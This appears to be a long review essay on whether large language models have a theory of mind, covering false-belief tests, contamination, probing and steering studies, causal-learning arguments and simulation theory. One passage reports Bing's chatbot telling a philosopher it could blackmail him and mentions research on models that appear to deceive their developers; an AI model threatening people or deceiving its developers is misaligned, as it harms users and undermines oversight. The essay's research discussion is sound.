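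That finding only partly supports Kosinski. The fact that plastic can be transparent is general knowledge, but inferring what a person knows from what she can see is central to the false-belief task. Transparency also doesn't explain the errors about the trusted friend or the label in Sam's own handwriting.

### Shortcuts and exposure to the tests

Critics have proposed several ways a model might pass without reasoning about beliefs. One is by using a shortcut, a feature of the story that happens to correlate with the right answer. Shapira and colleagues called their study of this problem *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) note that Shapira and colleagues demonstrated that models can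 exploit statistical shortcuts in these tests.

A shortcut can also produce a high score on a test of something other than false belief. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on a range of tasks. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, the models and people scored near the maximum on false belief, and GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony. Both GPT models had trouble with faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful or embarrassing without realizing it, but LLaMA2-70B did at least as well as people.

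Further analysis suggested that LLaMA2-70B was biased towards answering that the speaker did not know. The speaker in a faux pas never knows, so a model with this bias would be right every time without understanding the story. The controls in Kosinski's tasks guard against the same kind of error.

A model may also have been trained on the test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Strachan and colleagues took many of their tasks from earlier work, which GPT-4's training data probably included. GPT-4's near-perfect score on false belief is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of story. Kosinski's tasks are less likely to have been in the training data. An assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. But OpenAI may have used similar stories later, in post-training.

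*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to Kosinski, argues that such training is likely. Pang and colleagues point to the sudden improvement in newer models, which developers may have trained or engineered to solve these tasks. They also suggest simpler explanations. People with a theory of mind wrote the training text and gave the human feedback, so a model might reproduce the patterns of their reasoning by association alone. Pang and colleagues don't rule out that models have a theory of mind, but they want researchers to exclude these explanations first.

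The sudden improvement is weak evidence of special training. Under Kosinski's scoring, a rise from 90% to 98% accuracy on individual sentences would take a model from solving about 20% of the tasks to nearly 75%. Pang and colleagues also propose that a model has probably had explicit training on false-belief tasks if it wrongly infers a false belief when the container is transparent. But a model that had only read many Sally-Anne stories on the web could make the same mistake. The test can show that a model relies on a familiar plot, but not whether it learned the plot in pre-training or post-training.

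Kosinski had already answered part of this criticism in his article. He wrote that exposure to similar stories is "inevitable and central to our argument", since he thinks models learn about beliefs from such stories, as children partly do. He added that a model that had only memorized solutions could not adapt them to the controls and reversed stories. The first point is right, because learning from examples is still learning from text. Whether the second is right depends on how different the controls are from anything the model has read. Pang and colleagues therefore ask for tasks with a radically different structure, not just new names and objects.

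### Beliefs about beliefs

Researchers can also make a test harder by nesting mental states inside each other, as in the recursive mindreading test from the EPITOME collection. *Does reading words help you to read minds?* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) reports results for the test's four stories by level of nesting. On questions with one to four levels, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 was right 86% of the time and people 87%. From the fifth level on, GPT-3 no longer did reliably better than chance, but people still did at the seventh.

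To check whether the stories were in GPT-3's training data, Jones and colleagues gave the model the first half of each story and prompted it to continue. Its continuations were no closer to the originals when the prompt named the source, and none was a near-exact match. This makes memorization unlikely but does not rule it out.

Street and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and four other models with seven new stories on topics such as a death, an affair and rivalry at work. For each story, people and models judged whether statements about the characters' thoughts and feelings were true. The researchers collected 29,259 human responses. They count the reader's own thought as the first order, so their sixth order is the same as Jones and colleagues' fifth level.

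| Order | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 82% | 73% | 79% |
| 5 | 98% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 | 82% | 93% | 71% |
| All | 90% | 89% | 84% |

Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned model from Google. GPT-4 did well on questions about five nested mental states. GPT-3 had failed at this level, but its test used different stories and questions.

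Street and colleagues say that GPT-4 exceeded adult performance at the sixth order, but their statistical test found no significant difference. Each order has only 14 statements, which they presented in four ways, so GPT-4's 93% and the adults' 82% correspond to 52 and 46 right answers out of 56. GPT-4 and people differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. For the human scores, a statement counts as answered correctly if more than half of the people who saw it got it right, so the average person may have done worse than the table suggests.

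### Stating a belief and using it

In most of these tests, a model only has to say what somebody believes or where they will look. People also take others' beliefs into account without being asked about them. Suppose the milk in a sealed carton has gone sour, and Anna takes the carton to the till. A model might correctly say that she doesn't know the milk is sour. It should then predict that she will pay for it, and judge that buying it was reasonable given what she knew. If it instead predicts that she will complain to the cashier, it has failed to use its own correct answer.

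Gu and colleagues built the test *SimpleToM* in 2024 to measure this gap. They found that models that could identify what a character knew often failed to predict what the character would do, and did even worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. Similarly, Street and colleagues note that autistic people often pass structured theory-of-mind tests but find it hard to apply the same reasoning spontaneously.

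An answer about what Anna knows is therefore only partial evidence of theory of mind. Several teams responded in 2026 with tests in which a model must act on what others know.

### Making a character believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, reversed the false-belief task by telling a model what certain characters should end up believing. The model had to produce those beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. To make John wrongly believe that a book is in the box, for example, it could bring him in while the book is there, send him out and then move the book. It could not tell John anything. Harder tasks involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, or up to three such goals at once.

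The researchers used 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding, for 600 tasks in all. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of them and was the only one of the six models to outperform the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly matched people on false beliefs, and two older Claude models did much worse. Both models and people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, since a false belief requires hiding something from the character.

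The comparison with people is limited because the 40 participants used a click-and-drag interface while the models worked in text, and each task had only one human attempt. GPT-5's success varied more across settings, such as a hospital or a wedding, than people's did. The setting should have made little difference if GPT-5 were reasoning only about who had seen what.

Slater and colleagues also wrote a question-and-answer version of each task, in which the model read a story where the goals were achieved and then said who believed what. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions. A model that passed 90% of the question-and-answer tasks would then pass only about 54% of the tasks that required acting. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, showed no clear difference between the two versions,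 so it seems to have closed the gap between stating a belief and using it on this kind of task.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two models can coordinate without communicating. The game uses Schelling points, choices that stand out enough for people to settle on them without discussion. Each player gets a profession and the same four words, and both must pick the same word.

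Suppose that one player is a gardener, the other is a chef, and the words are "spade", "oven", "herbs" and "day". The best choice depends on who knows what, and the instructions tell both players this:

| What the players know | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "herbs" | It suits both of them |
| Only the gardener knows the other's profession | "oven" | The chef knows nothing about the gardener, so the gardener has to adapt |
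| Neither knows the other's profession | "day" | It is a common word that favours neither profession |

The researchers had 14 models play 90 games each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the best choice almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others did so in only about 20–30% of the games in which one player knew more. Two players choosing at random would both pick the best word in about 6% of games (1 in 16), so these models did show some ability. The most common mistake was that the better-informed player failed to allow for what the other didn't know.

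When neither player knew the other's profession, almost all the models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most failures came from a player choosing a word that suited its own profession, such as gardener, without taking into account that its partner could not know that profession.

Rocca and colleagues used only ten sets of professions and words. Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the sets, which may have made the word associations easier for it to recognize. In the last condition, a common word is the best choice only if the partner reasons the same way, so some people might well choose differently. Still, a model can't solve this test by remembering how the story usually ends, which is a clear advantage over the Sally-Anne task.

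### Playing against an opponent

The third test is a game from economics. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer and decided whether to inspect. It anticipated how the employee would respond to its choices, so the employee could do well only by avoiding predictable patterns or thinking a step further ahead than the program.

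| Player | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, asked to predict the opponent first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

The 67 human players averaged between 26.6 and 27.8, and neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4.1 with the special prompt differed significantly from them. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. The older models' poor results with an ordinary prompt therefore don't apply to the stronger models.

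But a high payoff does not prove that a model understood its opponent. DeepSeek predicted the employer's choice no better than chance, and Gemini did worse than chance. Both still earned far more than with the ordinary prompt. Groups that changed their choice more often from one round to the next also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped these two models partly by making them less predictable. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance, so its improvement is better evidence of reasoning about the opponent.

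Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured payoff and understanding separately. They had GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these studies, play hide-and-seek with two hiding places against programs whose "beliefs" about the other player are known numbers. This let them compare what the model said it thought its opponent expected with the true value.

GPT-5.4 chose the best available move in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it wasn't told the opponent's beliefs, and in 96.3% when it was given the correct beliefs. In a separate test, it had to work out the beliefs from the record of play. Its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for always answering 50%.

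This is almost the reverse of the gap in *SimpleToM*. GPT-5.4 used a belief very well once it had the right one, but it was poor at inferring the belief from behaviour. The samples are small, and the opponents are algorithms that update their expectations by formulas, which people might also find hard to follow. But stories usually make clear what each character has seen, so story-based tests largely leave out the harder part of theory of mind, inferring beliefs from behaviour.

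### What these scores can show about text

The strongest models' scores don't come from text pre-training alone. GPT-4 had instruction tuning and human feedback, and Street and colleagues suggest that its training on images may have helped with details such as a raised eyebrow. GPT-5 works through a problem before answering, which it may have learned largely in post-training.

Google's two models allow a cleaner comparison, because PaLM is the same model as Flan-PaLM without the instruction tuning. In the study by Street and colleagues, PaLM judged only 59% of the statements about mental states correctly, compared with 84% for Flan-PaLM. We can learn little from PaLM's score about what text alone had taught it about beliefs, because it seems to have had trouble with the question format itself. It also got only 60% of the purely factual statements right, and it answered "true" far more often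 when the choices were given as "true or false" than as "false or true".

GPT-3's results are more informative because Jones and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to two continuations, rather than requiring it to answer a question. The largest base version got 95% of the nested questions about other matters right, but only 65% of those about mental states. It had about 65 times as many parameters as the smallest base version, and scored 22 points higher on the questions about other matters but only two points higher on those about mental states. GPT-3 had learned from text to follow a long chain of relations, but not to follow a chain of beliefs equally well. But it was trained on only 300 billion tokens, a small fraction of what recent models get, so this result may be out of date.

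We can learn more about the effects of training on text from a post-trained model's failures than from its successes. GPT-5.4 was trained on a vast amount of text and then trained further, yet it could not reliably infer an opponent's beliefs from play. This makes it less likely that text alone would be enough for that task, unless post-training made the model worse at it. The successes of GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't show whether text supplied nearly all of the ability or only part of it.

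Ullman's alterations could help to decide between these possibilities. Researchers could run them on base models from before mid-training and, where the training data is public, count the stories about misleading labels in it. If a base model trained on few such stories still predicted that Sam would believe what she saw rather than the label, text would be the most likely source of that ability.

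## Could more scale give models a theory of minds?

A language model might pass many of the tests described so far with many separate rules, such as one for mislabelled bags and another for people who leave the room. Defenders of theory-theory, including the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, think people have something more unified. In their view, ordinary people understand each other much as scientists understand nature, with a theory that explains what they observe by causes they cannot observe. Premack and Woodruff justified the word "theory" in 1978 on the grounds that nobody can see a belief or a desire.

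On this view, what people see and hear causes their beliefs, and their beliefs and desires together cause their actions. Suppose Anna looks out of the window, sees rain and takes an umbrella. Someone with the theory can predict that she would have left it at home if the curtains had been closed. If she takes it on a dry day, they can infer that she expects rain. The same knowledge applies to a man who packs sun cream, whereas a collection of rules would need a new rule for him.

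Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, set out what a machine would need in order to have such a theory:

- Coherence: it combines beliefs, desires and costs in the same systematic way each time.
- Abstractness: it applies the same principles to situations that look very different.
- Consistency: its predictions from mental states to actions agree with its inferences from actions back to mental states.

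The machine's theory could differ from ours, as a child's differs from an adult's. The standard is therefore looser than requiring the machine to match human computation, but it is stricter than requiring it only to match human behaviour.

### Can text teach causes?

If theory of mind is a theory about causes, a learner that cannot understand causes cannot have one. The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues that language models are in this position. The argument of Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, has four steps:

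1. Theory of mind is a causal theory, with clauses such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
2. No system can learn what causes what purely from statistics about what occurs with what, unless it starts with some causal assumptions.
3. Standard language models learn from such statistics and start with no causal assumptions.
4. They therefore cannot understand causes, so they have no theory of mind.

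The second step comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, a learner knows which things tend to occur together. At the next, it knows what would happen if somebody intervened, and at the highest, what would have happened if things had been different. Tiehen illustrates the difference between the first two levels with church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied these records think drought explains the correlation, because long dry spells made people pray and also tended to end in rain.

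Invented numbers show why the records alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose that half of all months are droughts, that the church prays in 80% of drought months and 20% of the others, and that rain follows 60% of drought months and 30% of the others. Rain then follows 54% of the months with prayer and 36% of those without. But if somebody made the church pray every month, the chance of rain would stay at its overall average:

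P(rain | do(prayer)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

Here "do" marks an intervention. If prayer did cause rain, the records could show the same 54% and 36%, but making the church pray would raise the chance of rain to 54%. A learner with only the records could not tell whether prayer caused rain.

Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers dispute Pearl's claim about language models, and mainly works out what would follow if it were true. In that case, more text of any kind would not help, because the obstacle would be the type of evidence rather than the amount.

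One reply is that text, unlike a table of prayers and rainfall, often reports what happened when someone intervened. A diary may record that a village prayed for a wet Saturday and got sunshine. A novelist who writes that Mary told John where the book was, and that he went straight to the basket, is describing an intervention on John's belief and its result. The model learns only associations between pieces of text, but some of these connect what people did with what followed. Text also states causal conclusions outright. Readers of Tiehen's article, for example, can learn why prayer and rain went together in Murcia without studying the weather themselves.

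Tiehen could answer that a learner must already understand the word "causes" to learn anything from such statements. In his example, a small theory says that bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety, and anxiety causes nail-biting. Someone who had never heard of pain or anxiety could learn what they are from their places in this chain, but only if they knew what causing is. This is a fair point, but it changes the argument. Pearl's result concerns what a learner can infer by observing prayer and rain. It does not show that nobody could acquire the idea of a cause from millions of reports of people making things happen. A model that correctly predicted the results of interventions unlike any it had read about could do much of what the idea of a cause is used for. Writers choose which interventions to report, so the model might learn a distorted set of causes, but it would still learn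 about causes. Tiehen's second step is therefore too weak to show that scale cannot help.

Tiehen also needs to explain why models do well on false-belief tests. He suggests that they learn associations between mental words and other words. Children have to infer that someone is in pain, but the word "pain" appears in a model's training text just as the word "crying" does. This can't be the whole explanation, because larger versions of OLMo 2 distinguished between absent and present characters even in passages with no mention of what anyone thinks. The models may still be relying on associations, but those would have to include words for events as well as mental words.

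Tiehen's other reason for doubt is that a model with a theory of mind should use it all the time, for example to lie, plead or threaten when that would serve its goals. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it did nothing further. Tiehen grants that regular, purposeful deception would be much better evidence than a test score, and he mentions relevant research on models that appear to deceive their developers. Looking for such behavior may be a reasonable test for systems that pursue goals, but a base model only continues text, so its failure to manipulate anyone is weak evidence of what it has learned.

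### Testing GPT-4o for a single theory

Muchovej and colleagues tested the three requirements on OpenAI's GPT-4o in November 2024. In their first set of stories, a character stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o which fruit the character liked and what he believed was in each container, and asked which one he would open. They used all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents.

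The character should cross the room only if he thinks the basket contains fruit he likes and the box does not. This is the case in about 15% of the combinations. GPT-4o's predictions best matched a rule-based model of human reasoning that includes beliefs, desires and effort. Versions that left out some of these factors, including one that always chose the box, matched less well. GPT-4o therefore seemed to meet the first requirement, coherence.

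To test abstractness, the researchers moved the problem to a film festival. Action and romance films replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking, with one film starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. Each situation at the festival corresponds to one in the room, so a single theory should give matching answers. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's answers in the two settings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

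| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action, from beliefs and desires | 0.48 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires, from the action | 0.39 |

Only the inferences about beliefs carried over well. Some of the disagreement may still be reasonable, because someone with a single theory of minds could think that a person would walk 50 steps for an apple but not wait another 85 minutes for a romance.

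The test of consistency avoids this problem because it compares answers within one setting. Suppose that Jason likes only apples and thinks there are apples in the basket. A model predicts that he will cross the room with 95% probability if he believes the box contains only oranges, and with 5% probability if he believes it contains apples or both fruits. If these three beliefs are equally likely at first and Jason does cross the room, Bayes' rule gives

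P(he believes "only oranges" | he crosses) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05) ≈ 0.90

If the same model put this probability at 40%, its two answers could not come from one theory. GPT-4o's inferences did not match those its own predictions implied. It also fell short of a perfect score on a more lenient check, which required only that the mental states it inferred would lead it to predict the action it had just explained. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. The lenient check does not show that they are unrelated, but it does count against a single consistent theory.

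The result comes from a May 2024 version of one model, and much stronger models have appeared since. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly, but accept that larger models trained on more data could develop a theory of mind. GPT-5.4's performance at hide-and-seek gives their expectation some support. The model used an opponent's beliefs well when it was told them but inferred them poorly from play, so a gap between using beliefs and inferring them can persist in a much newer model.

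People may not meet this standard either. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) review brain studies and conclude that human theory of mind comes from many processes that vary with the task. They also argue that people often rely on habits and mental shortcuts, and reason about what someone is thinking only when these fail. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with rules rather than with people's answers. Giving people both sets of stories would show how much consistency it is fair to expect.

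### Reading and changing beliefs inside a model

A model may answer inconsistently even if it represents beliefs internally. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for such representations in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and trained probes to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

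They trained the probes on individual attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. A probe can't achieve this just by detecting the words "does not see", because Noor believes the oat-milk statement if she missed the swap and the almond-milk statement if she saw it. The probe has to use the statement and what Noor saw in combination. These probes only add up weighted signals, so the model had probably combined the two already.

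Yet Mistral answered only 33% of ordinary false-belief questions correctly. A probe finds any pattern that correlates with the correct label, whether or not the rest of the model uses it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also warns that probes may wrongly indicate that a model's world model is sound.

To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change. Zhu and colleagues did this by steering, which means pushing the activations of selected heads in a chosen direction. The table shows the results for Mistral and DeepSeek-7B, a chat model of about the same size. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model was right in both the true-belief and the false-belief version.

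| Model | Direction of steering | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral | "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral | "This is not true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral | "The character believes this, but it is not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek | "The character believes this" | 73% | 50% | 42% |
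| DeepSeek | "This is not true" | 65% | 46% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | "The character believes this, but it is not true" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering Mistral towards "the character believes this" made almost no difference, even though probes could read that information. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about what was true overpowered it. But steering along the direction that separated the character's belief from the truth nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions. In DeepSeek, the same kind of direction improved answers about false beliefs but worsened answers about true beliefs, so it mostly changed which answer the model tended to give.

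A theory should be useful for more than one task, so the researchers also applied the direction they had found with belief questions to two other tasks. In Mistral, the share of stories answered correctly in both versions rose from 26% to 33% for predicting actions and from 16% to 22% for inferring beliefs from actions. In DeepSeek, it rose from 31% to 37% on the first task but fell from 29% to 28% on the second. The tasks seem to share some representation of belief, but its influence is modest.

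Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) examined more model families and sizes. According to van Duijn and colleagues' summary, representations of belief became more accurate and reliable with model size and instruction tuning. This is some of the most direct evidence that scale helps. But changes in wording that should not have mattered altered the models' representations of other people's beliefs, while their representations of the facts stayed fairly stable. A theory of minds would be of little use if its estimate of what John believes depended on the wording of the question.

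### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps by which a model reaches its answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with something. Bob might pour beer into one and Carla coffee into another. The prompt asks what one of them believes a container holds, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they found the following procedure:

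1. As it reads the story, the model tags each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the tags of the character and container that belong with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, it matches their tags with the stored ones and retrieves the tag "second drink".
4. It uses this tag to find the word itself, "coffee".

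Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps lookbacks, because in them the model retrieves information it stored at an earlier position. They suggest that training on text would favour lookbacks because a model cannot predict which details of a story will matter later, and so benefits from storing them where it can find them again.

To check the procedure, they transplanted the model's internal state from a second story into its processing of the first. The second story had new drinks and the reverse order, and its correct answer was "tea", the drink mentioned first. If the transplanted state contained the word itself, the model should answer "tea". If it contained only the tag "first drink", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. States from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", while those from after layer 56 produced "tea". "Beer" wasn't the correct answer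 in either story, so the "beer" answers are hard to explain unless the model was using such tags.

When the story states that Bob can observe Carla, a third lookback retrieves information about Carla so that the model can use what she did to answer a question about Bob's beliefs.

This procedure does not depend on particular names or drinks, which counts against the view that models only repeat familiar plots. But it covers just a small part of a theory of minds. The story states who can see whom, and the model does not have to combine beliefs with desires or predict an action. Much the same tagging could track which coat belongs to which guest. The researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, 80 in each experiment, so their results explain how the model succeeds, but not how often or why it fails. The three models they studied were all instruction-tuned, so text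 pre-training may not be the only source of the procedure.

### Do beliefs and conversation share resources?

People use theory of mind to understand what speakers mean, as well as to predict where someone will look for an object. If someone says "nice job" after you drop a tray, you need to consider what they think of your performance to understand the remark. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same internal resources for pragmatic reasoning as for theory of mind, as we would expect if one theory served both.

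Across 48 open models, accuracy on theory of mind tasks and accuracy on pragmatics tasks had a correlation of 0.68. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, so this alone means little. However, theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than grammar scores did.

The researchers then looked for the relevant parts of 20 models by comparing similar stories. In one, Nora tries to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch shows him an offer of one euro, and he rejects it. One question is about what Ben believes, and the other is about how much money he ends up with. They found the network units whose activity differed most between questions about mental states and other questions, and switched those units off, at most 1% of the total. Accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics fell more than when they switched off the same number of units that had shown little difference.

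Switching off the units did not clearly harm performance on grammar, but the data did not confirm that it harmed pragmatics more than grammar. Only three of the eight ways of choosing units had all the predicted effects on theory of mind and pragmatics. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Switching off units that help a model follow a story or choose between answers would also harm performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and a grammar test would not reveal this. A stricter comparison would use equally complicated stories about machines or the weather that involve no minds.

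### Why the range of the text matters

Even if a model represents and uses beliefs, it may do so correctly only in familiar situations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this problem outside social reasoning in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan, and the models learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly. But performance collapsed when the researchers forced the models to take unlikely but possible detours. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, the street map implied by the models' predictions was incoherent, full of impossible streets and flyovers.

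They gave the two Othello models the same kind of test. After detours, the model trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The first model may also have been trained on more games, since a program can generate as many random games as researchers want. Its wider coverage of positions may therefore not be the only reason it succeeded.

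Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy on one measure. But learning the layout is easier than predicting moves correctly from every position. A follow-up study by Vafa and colleagues in 2025 found a similar gap in physics. Models trained on the orbits of planets predicted their paths accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions, unlike Newton's, did not carry over well to new problems. This resembles theory of mind, where a learner also has to infer hidden causes from visible behaviour.

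Human writing, like championship games, covers only some of the possibilities. In a story with three characters and four events, where each character either sees or misses each event, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible patterns of who saw what. Writers keep reusing a few of them, such as the one in which a single person misses the crucial moment. They also rarely state that someone who has just put a book in a basket thinks it is there. OLMo 2 tended to get this wrong about Mary, which is the kind of error that poor coverage would produce.

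More text of the same kind would supply more examples of rare situations, but learning to handle them would still barely reduce the model's average penalty. If a situation affects one token in a billion, and handling it correctly lowers the penalty on that token by 3, the average penalty falls by three billionths, however long the text is. A larger model may have room to learn such details, so increasing the number of parameters along with the text is more promising than adding text alone. Neither approach would supply examples of situations that nobody writes about.

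The comparison with Othello may be too pessimistic in one respect. A list of moves never states the rules, but people often write that someone acted on a mistaken belief and explain why. A model could learn a general principle from these explanations and apply it to new situations, much as a person can learn the rules of Othello from a leaflet. But GPT-4o must have been trained on many such explanations, and its predictions were still inconsistent with its inferences.

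Researchers could also try to improve coverage by generating stories about unlikely situations. This is easy when the answer depends only on who saw what, as in the stories about Bob and Carla, because a program can work it out. It is much harder to do for stories about jealousy, tact or a change of heart. A program can generate random Othello games because its author knows the rules, but nobody has written rules that reliably determine what a jealous person will do next.

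## Could more scale let models simulate minds?

People can often guess what a jealous friend will do next, though few could write down the rules. According to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s, they don't need rules because they can try out the situation on their own minds. Suppose a cinema projector breaks ten minutes before the end of a film, and you want to predict whether Maria, who is in the audience, will ask for her money back. On this theory, you take three steps:

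1. You imagine being in Maria's situation, having paid for a ticket and missed the ending. This is pretend input, because you feed it to your mind without believing it.
2. You let your own decision process run on this input, but you don't act on the result.
3. You attribute the result to Maria. If you would ask for a refund, you predict that she will.

You need to know what has happened to Maria, and her mind has to work much like yours, but you don't need a law that connects disappointment with complaints.

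The three philosophers disagree about details that matter for machines. Goldman thought simulators must recognize the state they end up in, by a kind of introspection, before they can attribute it to someone else. Gordon thought they could look at the world instead. People usually answer "Do I believe it's raining?" by checking whether it is raining, and they can answer the same question about Maria by considering how things look from her position. Heal's version is the easiest for a machine to satisfy because, as *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) summarizes it, how the process works doesn't matter as long as it results in similar mental states.

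The characteristic error of simulation is attributing your own knowledge to the other person. If you know that this cinema never gives refunds, you may predict that Maria won't ask for one, even though she doesn't know the policy. Economists named this the curse of knowledge in 1989. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a related experiment by Keysar and colleagues, in which listeners interpreting a speaker's words took into account objects that the speaker could not see.

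### A simulator without a life of its own

The obvious objection is that a language model has no experience of its own to use in a simulation. You can predict Maria's reaction because you have wanted to see the end of a film and know what disappointment is like, but a base model has never wanted that. Van Duijn and colleagues say that simulation presupposes a body and a mental and emotional life of one's own.

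The usual reply is that models write as characters all the time, so prediction itself may work by adopting a perspective. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a model can infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely writer and use them to predict what comes next. If a letter begins with an angry account of a broken projector, for example, the next sentence depends on what the writer wants. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds similarly described chatbots as systems that produce what a certain character would say.

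Role play resembles human simulation in one way, because the same network continues both Maria's letter and the cinema manager's reply, and only the input changes. But people simulate Maria with a process they also use to make their own decisions, and a base model has no decisions of its own to make. People also resemble Maria because they are human, whereas a model resembles her only to the extent that its training text has made it similar.

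The reply also describes a model's output more than the process that produces it. An actor can play a jealous husband by remembering how jealousy feels or by following rules about how jealous men behave, and the audience may not notice the difference. False-belief stories add another difficulty because the writer is usually an all-knowing narrator. A model that adopts the narrator's perspective on John and his book has the information that the book is in the basket, but to predict where John will look, it must still infer what the narrator thinks John believes.

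### Prompting a model to take a perspective

Wilf and colleagues prompted models to carry out the first step of simulation explicitly. Their method, SimToM (unrelated to the test SimpleToM), uses two prompts. The first contains a story and an instruction to list the events a character knows about. The second contains only those events and the question to be answered. In one story, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk without her seeing. If the question is what she believes she served, the model's response to the first prompt should leave out the swap, so the second prompt won't mention oat milk.

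They tested four chat models on two collections of false-belief stories. A program generates the stories in ToMi from templates, while GPT-4 wrote the more natural ones in BigToM. The table shows accuracy on false-belief questions. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%, but a model can score lower if it declines to answer or keeps answering with what is actually true instead of what the character believes.

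| Model | BigToM: ordinary prompt | BigToM: "step by step" | BigToM: SimToM | ToMi: ordinary prompt | ToMi: "step by step" | ToMi: SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 48% | 32% | 71% | 28% | 24% | 40% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 41% | 52% | 62% | 39% | 17% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41% | 56% | 71% | 67% | 34% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 93% | 92% | 26% | 74% | 88% |

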